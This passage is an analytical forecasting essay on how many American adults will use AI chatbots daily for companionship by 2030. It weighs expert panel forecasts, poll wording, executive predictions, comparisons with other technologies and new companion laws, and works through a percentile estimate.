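To settle the question, the organisers will accept a representative poll on daily use of AI for "companionship, emotional support, social interaction, or simulated relationships", which is much broader than companionship alone. In Pew's survey, the share using AI for emotional support or advice was two and a half times the share using it for companionship. A poll that used the full list could therefore produce a figure well above AP-NORC's 6% even if nobody had changed their behaviour.

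An even broader poll could already make the forecast look correct. Shimabukuro (2026) objects that the Imagining the Digital Future Center's 27% figure for companion users would include someone who asks ChatGPT for a limerick about their cat. About 10% of online adults are companion users by that survey's definition and also open a chatbot daily, for any purpose. That matches the panel's median for 2027, but the organisers should not accept it as a count of daily companionship.

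If no suitable poll exists, they plan to survey at least 1,000 adults themselves through an online platform such as Prolific. If the true share were 10%, a sample of that size would usually give a result between 8% and 12%, which would be precise enough to distinguish the panel's forecast from no growth. However, people who are paid to answer online surveys may use AI more than others do.

Restatements of the forecast have already changed its meaning. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) summarises it as a prediction that 10% of adults "will use an AI companion daily by 2027", and describes AI companionship as involving systems designed for lasting emotional support. The original question also covers ChatGPT, where most of this use seems to happen. The same chapter's highlights also misstate the panel's forecast for AI-assisted work hours in 2030 as 80% instead of 18%.

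### Reasons for high and low answers

Experts who forecast high use of AI companions often began their reasoning with loneliness. One cited the US Surgeon General's 2023 declaration of a loneliness epidemic affecting about half of adults. This shows that many people might want company, as they did before chatbots existed, but the forecast depends on how many will accept it from an AI. In a 2026 Ipsos and Google survey, 36% of Americans said they were "not excited at all" about using AI for companionship, the highest share among the countries that Stanford HAI reports.

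Another argument for high forecasts was that companions would become more capable and remember more about their users. This argument looks stronger now because AI has since improved faster than the panel expected. One respondent imagined companions in virtual reality or as holograms. If widespread use depends on these technologies, poor headset sales are a reason for doubt.

Panelists also discussed devices people already own. One had Grok in the car, Alexa in the kitchen and Meta's assistant in a pair of glasses. This panelist did not use any of them for companionship but wrote, "I do miss them when not available." Another thought that constant access would turn companionship into many brief exchanges during the day. Reported use could then rise considerably without anyone deciding to get an AI friend, and the result would depend even more on how a pollster words the question.

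Both optimists and sceptics expected young people to use companions more than older people. Optimists inferred that use would spread as today's teenagers grew up, and one wrote that young teens already had "much higher usage patterns" than adults. Pew's later figures only partly support this, since fewer teenagers than adults under 30 reported getting emotional support from chatbots. Sceptics expected older people to resist and the novelty to wear off.

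The main argument for low forecasts was that people prefer human company. "Nothing can replace real human interactions," one respondent wrote, and another expected most people to find artificial company unfulfilling or to see relying on it as a kind of failure. The panel's median forecast could still be correct if this is true of most people, because it requires only 15% of adults to use companions by 2030. Sceptics also pointed to suicides that companion use may have contributed to, and expected these deaths to reduce trust and lead to regulation. Many optimists thought regulation unlikely. Character.AI's restrictions on under-18s show that lawsuits can also limit use, though restricting minors does not directly affect a forecast about adults.

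Two respondents used comparisons that give very different ceilings for use. One chose Facebook, which about half of American adults used daily in 2021. The other chose therapy, which they said a quarter of adults receive, and expected use to level off there. Neither comparison is close, since people joined Facebook because their friends were on it, which is not a reason to talk to an AI alone. The therapy figure seems to come from a survey in which 23% of adults had received mental health counselling or medication in the past year, so the share in therapy is lower. Few people in therapy go daily, but a chatbot is much cheaper and available at any hour.

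### "Everyone will have an AI companion"

Technology executives have made larger claims with less detail. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, predicted that "in five years, everyone will have an AI companion that knows them deeply" in a clip that Windows Central (2026) traces to a post of January 15, 2026. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman Predicts 'Personal AI Companions' For Everyone* (2026) places the prediction at the World Economic Forum in Davos five days later, so Suleyman may have made it more than once. Both dates put the deadline in January 2031.

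Suleyman had made a similar five-year forecast before. In September 2023, while running the chatbot company Inflection AI, he predicted that everyone would have an AI personal assistant within five years, according to Tech Newsday's *DeepMind’s co-founder predicts AI assistants for everyone within 5 years* (2023). That put the deadline in September 2028. His later forecast changed "assistant" to "companion" and set a deadline more than two years later, but both described an AI that would know the user personally.

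Taken literally, both forecasts will almost certainly fail because about a quarter of the world's population was still offline at the end of 2025. A charitable reading replaces "everyone" with most people in rich countries, but the main difficulty is then what "has" means. Anyone with a smartphone already "has" an AI that will talk to them, in the sense that they can open one for free. If having a companion means regularly using AI for company, the panel's median of 15% of American adults by the end of 2030 contradicts Suleyman's forecast, and even a panelist in the top quarter expected much less than half.

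Suleyman has been fairly open about why he makes such statements. In AP News' *Microsoft's AI division head wants to create a lasting relationship* (2025), he said Microsoft was "really trying to land this idea" of a personalised companion for everybody. In an essay for Time, he called the AI companion both "a call to action" and "a prediction". Microsoft can put its assistant on hundreds of millions of computers, which gives it some power to make the prediction come true, but Meta had similar power over the metaverse.

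In a 2025 podcast interview, Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants about 15. He thought AI could help fill the gap, but he gave no date or number of users, so his claim can't be scored as a forecast.

### When the forecasts can be scored

The first useful test is the panel's question for 2027, which closes on January 1, 2028. The organisers will accept any suitable poll from the 12 months before that date.

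| Forecast | Due | Data that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Panel: 10% of US adults daily | January 1, 2028 | A representative poll from 2027 |
| Suleyman: an AI assistant for everyone | September 2028 | Surveys of regular assistant use |
| ARK Invest: $70–150 billion | End of 2030 | Company accounts and app-store estimates |
| Panel: 15% of US adults daily | January 1, 2031 | A representative poll from 2030 |
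| Suleyman: an AI companion for everyone | January 2031 | Surveys, once someone defines "have" |
| 360iResearch: $989 million | 2032 | Only its own later estimates |
| Global Market Insights: $115 billion | 2034 | Only its own later estimates |
| Fortune Business Insights: $436 billion | 2034 | Only its own later estimates |
| Panel: 30% of US adults daily | January 1, 2041 | A representative poll from 2040 |

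ARK's forecast can be checked without precise data. If companion revenue in 2030 is $2 billion by one count and $6 billion by another, $70 billion will have been far too high by either count. The market-research firms' forecasts are harder to check because no outside body measures the mix of chatbots, office software and devices that each firm counts. A firm's later report can match its earlier one simply by applying the forecast growth rate to the old estimate.

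The panel's forecast needs the most careful measurement, because a few percentage points could decide whether it succeeds or fails. In 2027, AP-NORC could help by asking half its sample the July 2025 question word for word and the other half the broader version from the panel's rules. The first half's answers would show whether daily use had grown, and comparing the halves would show how much of any further increase came from the wording. The panel could also update its forecast. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the panel repeated an earlier question for the first time in 2026, but that question was about AI's overall effect on society.

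## A worked forecast of daily AI companion use in 2030

The expert panel's median forecast of 15% for 2030 started from one poll result, 6%. A forecaster can instead multiply several quantities that surveys have measured separately, which makes it easier to see where the uncertainty comes from. The forecast below does this for American adults at the end of 2030. It is only an illustration, because several of its inputs are judgements, and someone who chose different ones could reasonably get half or twice the result.

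### The question and the survey

The forecast concerns answers to this question: "How often, if at all, do you use an AI chatbot or other AI system for companionship or emotional support?" The possible answers are "several times a day", "about once a day", "several times a week", "less often" and "never". Anyone who chooses one of the first two counts as a daily user.

The wording leaves out "advice", which would bring in people who ask how to word a difficult email. It also leaves out "social interaction", which the panel's rules include. Small changes in wording can affect the result more than four years of growth. In a George Mason University survey of 507 adults in December 2025, about 15% said they used chatbots daily to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs, according to Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress*. If that question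 settled the forecast, 15% could be right without any growth.

The survey should take place in November or December 2030 and question at least 5,000 adults from a randomly recruited panel, like the one Pew uses. Pew's margin of error for a sample of that size is 1.6 percentage points for a result near 50%. For a result near 5%, it shrinks to about

1.6 × 2 × √(0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.7 points

which is precise enough to tell 5% from 7%. If no pollster plans to ask the question, the forecaster should pay for it to be added to an existing survey. Otherwise the forecast could end up like the Metaculus question on romantic companions, which nobody could settle.

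### The present level

About 49% of American adults use chatbots, and 20% of those users get emotional support or advice from them. That 20% leaves out some of the 8% who use chatbots for companionship, but it includes some people who only want advice. If these errors roughly cancel, a fifth of chatbot users, or about 10% of adults, use them for company or support.

The share of these people who do so daily differs between surveys. Among Kirk and colleagues' British participants, 33% had used AI this way in the past year and 4% did so daily, so daily users made up 12% of past-year users. In the AP-NORC poll behind the panel's starting figure, the corresponding figures were 16% and 6%, which makes the share 38%. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) asked about companion platforms such as Replika. About 20% of respondents had used one, and 7.6% of those users (1.5% of the whole sample)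 did so daily.

A ratio of 12% would put daily use among American adults at 1.2%, and 38% would put it at 3.8%. The forecast starts from the midpoint ratio of 25%, which gives 2.5%.

Rainie and Husser's survey provides a rough check. Of the 27% of online adults they classed as companion users, 36% used a chatbot daily, and 29% of those daily users had turned to AI because of loneliness in the previous six months. Multiplying the three gives 2.8% of online adults. The same calculation for those who discussed their feelings with AI gives 4.3%. Both are upper limits on daily companion use, because the daily chatbot use could be for any purpose.

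### Three inputs for 2030

**Chatbot users.** The share of adults who use ChatGPT rose from 18% in July 2023 to 44% in February 2026, though until this year Pew asked whether people had ever used it. Growth will have to slow. When Gottfried and colleagues asked people who don't use chatbots about the next 12 months, 5% said they were highly likely to start and 16% said somewhat likely. If both groups started, use would reach about 60% of adults. 40% of non-users, or 20% of all adults, said they were "not at all likely" to start. If they still didn't use chatbots in 2030 but everyone else did, use would reach 80%. The middle case is 75%, the low case is 63%, and the high case is 90%.

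**The share of users who want company or support** could fall from its present 20%, because most people who have yet to take up chatbots are older, and older people use them less for support. It could also rise as chatbots improve and today's young users age. One in five adults under 30 gets emotional support or advice from chatbots, and roughly six in ten use them, so the share among young users is about a third. The middle case of 25% assumes that the share among all users moves part of the way towards that level. The low case is 16%, and the high case is 40%, which is above today's share among young users.

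The **daily share** is the proportion of companion users who use AI for companionship every day. It can be at most about 50% today, because only about half of Rainie and Husser's companion users who had discussed feelings with AI or used it out of loneliness opened a chatbot every day for any purpose. The middle case for 2030 is 30%, slightly above the 25% assumed for today, because more people will probably keep a chatbot open all day. The low and high cases are 15% and 60%.

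| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use chatbots | 63% | 75% | 90% |
| Users who want company or support | 16% | 25% | 40% |
| Of these, the share who do so daily | 15% | 30% | 60% |
| Result: share of all adults | 1.5% | 5.6% | 22% |

### From three cases to percentiles

The low and high results are not the 10th and 90th percentiles. If each input has a one-in-ten chance of falling below its low case and the inputs are independent, the chance that all three will is one in a thousand.

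A better range comes from treating the errors as ratios. The low and high cases differ from the middle by a factor of 1.2 for the first input, 1.6 for the second and 2 for the third. If the logarithm of each input follows a normal distribution and the inputs are independent, the 10th and 90th percentiles of the result differ from the middle by a factor of

e^√((ln 1.2)² + (ln 1.6)² + (ln 2)²) ≈ 2.36

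This gives a 10th percentile of 2.4%, a median of 5.6% and a 90th percentile of 13%.

The inputs are probably not quite independent. Kirk and colleagues found that heavy AI users were 11 times as likely as others to have sought company or support from AI, so anything that makes people use chatbots more would tend to raise the second and third inputs together, which would widen the range. But if chatbot use spreads mainly to reluctant newcomers, the first input would rise as the second fell, which would narrow the range.

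The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Input changed | Result if low | Result if high |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use chatbots | 4.7% | 6.8% |
| Users who want company or support | 3.6% | 9.0% |
| The share who do so daily | 2.8% | 11.3% |

The share of AI companion users who use one daily accounts for about two-thirds of the variance in the forecast, and the number of chatbot users accounts for less than a twentieth. Most published statistics and company announcements concern the number of users, so a forecaster could follow them closely for four years and still be almost as uncertain. A single survey question about how often people use AI companions would reduce that uncertainty more.

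### The case for comparing companions with the metaverse and crypto

The three inputs are all about AI companions, and forecasters who reason only from the details of their own case can easily miss how similar cases turned out. The obvious comparisons are virtual worlds and cryptocurrency, which attracted the same kind of publicity, investment and sales claims.

Publicity is a poor guide to whether people will adopt a technology. The metaverse and NFTs fell short of forecasts despite being widely publicized, but so were social media and ChatGPT, which many people now use.

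Meta built headsets and virtual worlds that had little other use if people stayed away. AI companies spend far more, but mainly on models that also write software and answer questions, so they can succeed without companionship. This spending will probably keep conversation with AI cheap or free through 2030, whether or not many people want it for company. Cryptocurrency is a different case because its buyers, unlike companion users, hope to profit.

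The comparison is strongest for sales claims. Forecasts that everyone will have a companion, and market estimates in the tens of billions of dollars, resemble what executives and research firms published about the metaverse. This is a good reason to ignore those forecasts, but it is much weaker evidence about how many people will use companions, because sellers may exaggerate whether the market turns out to be small or large.

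### The case for treating companions differently

AI companions need no new device, as people who reject the comparison point out. Only 1% of the companion users in Rainie and Husser's data mainly reached chatbots through something other than a phone or computer. But removing that obstacle helps only if people want the product. Horizon Worlds also had a phone app, and it did not become popular even though millions of people downloaded the app.

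People can also find companionship in products they already use. In the same survey, 81% of companion users named ChatGPT or Gemini as the chatbot they used most, while 1% named Character.AI. General-purpose chatbots already have users who need only another reason to talk to them, whereas new virtual worlds had to build an audience from nothing. But availability doesn't guarantee use. Meta has put its AI assistant into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and roughly seven in ten American adults use Facebook, but Gottfried and colleagues found that only 14% of adults used Meta AI.

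A third argument is that people return to companion apps. *Large Language Models in the UK* found that 44% of people who had ever used a companion platform used one at least weekly, while 31% had tried one only once or twice. Company figures suggest that fewer people return. Replika reported more than 40 million users in 2025, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), but has only about 2 million a month, or one in twenty. Second Life kept a larger share of the people who had logged in. The figures may differ because survey respondents forget apps they opened once, while a company's total includes abandoned and duplicate accounts. Repeat use is real, but the survey probably overstates how common it is.

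On balance, the sceptics' comparison with the metaverse and crypto is poor for the supply of AI companions but still plausible for demand. Companies will certainly offer companions to nearly everyone. It is less certain that most people who try one will go on to use it daily, and the forecast depends most on how many do.

### Voice assistants, social media and online dating

Three other technologies may be closer comparisons because each concerns either talking to a machine or using one to find company.

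Voice assistants spread quickly through products that people already had. By 2017, 46% of American adults used one, mostly on their phones. Amazon put its Echo speaker on general sale in 2015, and four years later a quarter of adults had a smart speaker at home. Growth then slowed sharply, and by February 2026 the share had reached only 35%. People mainly used the speakers for music, timers and weather reports. For years, the makers hoped that owners would have longer conversations with the assistants, but the assistants were bad at it. Today's chatbots are very good at conversation, so the slowdown may reflect the limits of the old technology more than people's reluctance to talk to a machine.

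Social media is the most encouraging precedent for widespread daily use. Pew found that 5% of American adults used it in 2005, half in 2011 and 72% in 2021, and many of them visited daily. But each person who joined gave their friends another reason to join. A friend's use of an AI companion doesn't make having one more useful, though it may make using one less embarrassing.

Embarrassment was an early obstacle for online dating as well. Match.com opened in 1995, yet 20 years later only 15% of American adults had ever used a dating site or app. Smartphone apps then helped to double this to 30% by 2019. It was still 30% in 2022, when only 9% had used one in the past year, partly because people who find a partner usually stop. AI companion users have no equivalent reason to stop, although some lonely people will presumably do so after making friends.

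The next table applies each technology's average growth rate to the estimated 2.5% of adults who use AI daily for company or support. It includes cryptocurrency as the comparison a pessimist would choose.

| Comparison | Share of US adults | Growth over five years | Daily AI use after the same growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 5% in 2005, 50% in 2011 | 6.8-fold | 17% |
| Online dating, ever used | 15% in 2015, 30% in 2022 | 1.6-fold | 4% |
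| Smart speakers at home | 25% in 2019, 35% in 2026 | 1.3-fold | 3% |
| Cryptocurrency, any use in past year | 12% in 2021, 10% in 2025 | 0.8-fold | 2% |

These numbers depend a lot on the starting dates. Smart speakers would look like one of the fastest successes in consumer electronics if measured from 2015 instead of 2019. Also, none of the four shares measures daily use. The table is still a useful check because its spread of 2% to 17% is similar to the range from the three inputs. Three of the four results are below 5.6%, which is a reason to lower the median slightly, to 5%.

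Voice assistants seem the best single comparison because they are also general products, with conversation for its own sake as one use among many. But using only that comparison would leave out the possibility that companionship becomes a habit like checking social media, which matters most for the upper end of the range.

### Laws and age limits

Most new restrictions protect children, but this forecast covers only adults. People who are 14 to 17 now will be 18 to 21 by the end of 2030, when they will make up about 6% of adults. According to *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026), 64% of American teenagers use chatbots, and 72% of young people in a Common Sense Media survey had tried an AI companion. Suppose that 10% of those aged 18 to 21 would have used AI daily for company at the end of 2030, and that Character.AI's age limit and similar rules halve this by preventing the habit from forming.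 The share of all adults who use AI daily for company would fall by only 0.3 percentage points.

California's first companion law took effect in January 2026. It requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to remind children of this every three hours, according to TechInformed's *California passes SB 243*. Users injured by a violation may sue. In September 2026 the state added independent audits of how developers handle risks to children and limits on children's chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The disclosures are unlikely to deter many adults, who mostly know that ChatGPT is not a person.

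New York has gone further. Since November 2025, its companion law has required operators to notify users regularly during long conversations, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*. From January 1, 2027, a second law will ban a dozen "unsafe" features for under-18s, including flattery and any suggestion that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child, according to Levy (2026) in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

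The second law could affect adults because it also protects anyone whose age a company has not checked. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes that the law's definition covers AI systems that give "ongoing, adaptive responses", whether or not companies market them as companions. ChatGPT would seem to qualify, although no court or regulator has yet applied the law to a particular product. An adult who refuses an age check would therefore get a less warm and personal chatbot. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, by LaCasse, reports that to make checks less intrusive, companies must offer a method that doesn't need government identification and must delete the age data afterwards.

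New York has only about 6% of the country's adults, so the effect will be small unless other states copy the law or companies apply it everywhere. Suppose the restrictions do spread nationwide, a quarter of adult users never prove their age, and the restrictions halve daily companion use among that quarter. The national share would then fall by an eighth, from 5% to 4.4%.

China's rules show what stricter regulation might look like. Since July 2026, companion services there have had to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to intervene when someone shows signs of dependency, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that the services may not offer minors romantic partners or virtual relatives. Around the same time, the companies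 behind the chatbots Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao announced that they were suspending the chatbots' AI agent features. The timing suggests that large companies may prefer removing a feature for everyone to working out who may use it. American companies could do the same, which would reduce adult use far more than the requirements of any current state law would.

### OpenAI's policies

OpenAI's decisions matter more than those of any companion app because so many people use ChatGPT for companionship. OpenAI has considered allowing erotic conversations for adults, but after repeated delays it left the plan without a launch date, according to the Brazilian newspaper column *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that in August OpenAI began moving all users it identifies as under 18 to a version that avoids romantic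 language and doesn't imply that it has feelings. Levy notes that eight states sued OpenAI in October, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults, which gives the company another reason for caution.

Even if an adult mode did launch, it would probably have a modest effect on the forecast. About 2% of online adults have recently used AI for romantic chat. If an adult mode doubled that share, and a quarter of the new users came back daily, the forecast would rise by half a percentage point. The rise would be smaller if some of them didn't regard erotica as companionship.

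A more important policy is how warm ChatGPT is by default. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 leading models released from 2023 to 2025 and found they became slightly more relationship-seeking each year. If that trend continues, people may start confiding in assistants without deciding to look for a companion. Lawsuits and laws against flattery pressure companies to make assistants less relationship-seeking.

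### What people say they are willing to do

In YouGov's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI exacerbating mental health problems*, 10% of American adults said in spring 2026 that they definitely or probably could form a deep emotional bond with an AI companion, and another 1% said they already had. Fifty-nine percent said they definitely could not. Sixteen percent of adults under 45 thought they could, compared with 5% of older adults.

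If half of the 11% who thought they could ever become attached to AI used a companion daily in 2030, daily use would be 5.5%, close to the worked forecast. But the agreement is partly luck, because people can want company without a deep bond. In the same pair of surveys, a larger share, 14%, had already talked to AI for companionship.

An earlier survey of adults under 40, reported in the Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Relationships*, likewise found that 1% had an AI friend and 10% were open to one. Another 32% had mixed feelings or were unsure. This undecided group could be a source of rapid growth, as the Institute suggests, but many people who are unsure about a product never try it.

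Romance appeals to fewer people. Only 6% of respondents in the YouGov surveys thought they could have a romantic relationship with a chatbot, and 8% in Verasight's *Few Americans would consider AI as a romantic partner* (2026) said they were likely to consider one. Both figures are so low that careless answers could account for a good part of them.

Public disapproval may not prevent use. In June 2026, 39% of adults thought chatbots did more harm than good to people who used them for loneliness, and 19% thought the opposite, according to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. Adults under 30 were more negative, at 49% to 23%, yet they are the age group most likely to get emotional support from chatbots. Opinions can also change quickly. The share of under-30s who would be comfortable with an AI therapist rose from 23% in August 2025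 to 37% in spring 2026, though each figure probably comes from only a couple of hundred people.

None of this justifies moving the median from 5%. Most of the plausible effects of laws and company policies are smaller than one percentage point, and some would raise use while others would lower it. A result below 2.4% is slightly more likely, though, because a large company could withdraw companionship features altogether.

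### The forecast and two simpler methods

The final forecast for the share of adults using AI companions daily in 2030 has a median of 5%, a 10th percentile of 2% and a 90th percentile of 13%. This implies roughly a one-in-six chance that the share will exceed 10%, and a one-in-fourteen chance that it will exceed 15%.

A simple trend is hard to calculate because no pollster has repeated the same question about companionship. The closest figures are AP-NORC's 16% who had used AI for companionship by July 2025 and YouGov's 14% the following spring. The surveys differ too much to show a decline, but they don't suggest growth either. Without growth, daily use would stay at 2.5%. General chatbot use rose by 16 percentage points in 18 months, according to the Pew Research Center. At that rate, it would reach 100% of adults at about the end of 2030. If the same proportion of users as today then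 sought company daily, daily companion use would be 5%.

The other shortcut is to discount a published forecast for hype, but the result then depends almost entirely on the size of the discount.

| Method | Daily use at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| No change from 2026 | 2.5% |
| Straight-line growth in chatbot use, same habits | 5% |
| Panel median, no discount | 15% |
| Panel median, discounted by Crypto.com's error (2.4) | 6% |
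| Panel median, discounted by Gartner's metaverse error (about 10) | 1.5% |
| Panel median, adjusted for the error on AI use at work (0.7) | 21% |
| Worked forecast, median | 5% |

A tenfold discount implies that daily use will fall below its likely present level. That could happen, but Gartner's mistake about virtual worlds is not enough reason to expect it. Experts underestimated AI's share of work tasks, and correcting for that error would raise the forecast. The forecast therefore depends largely on which correction the forecaster chooses.

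The worked forecast's median is a third of the panel's, mainly because it starts from a lower level. The panel expected daily use to grow 2.5-fold from 6%, while the worked forecast has it doubling from 2.5%. The panel's question is also broader, so both forecasts could be right. If a good 2027 survey using the narrower wording put daily use at 6%, the same doubling would give 12% by 2030, removing most of the disagreement.
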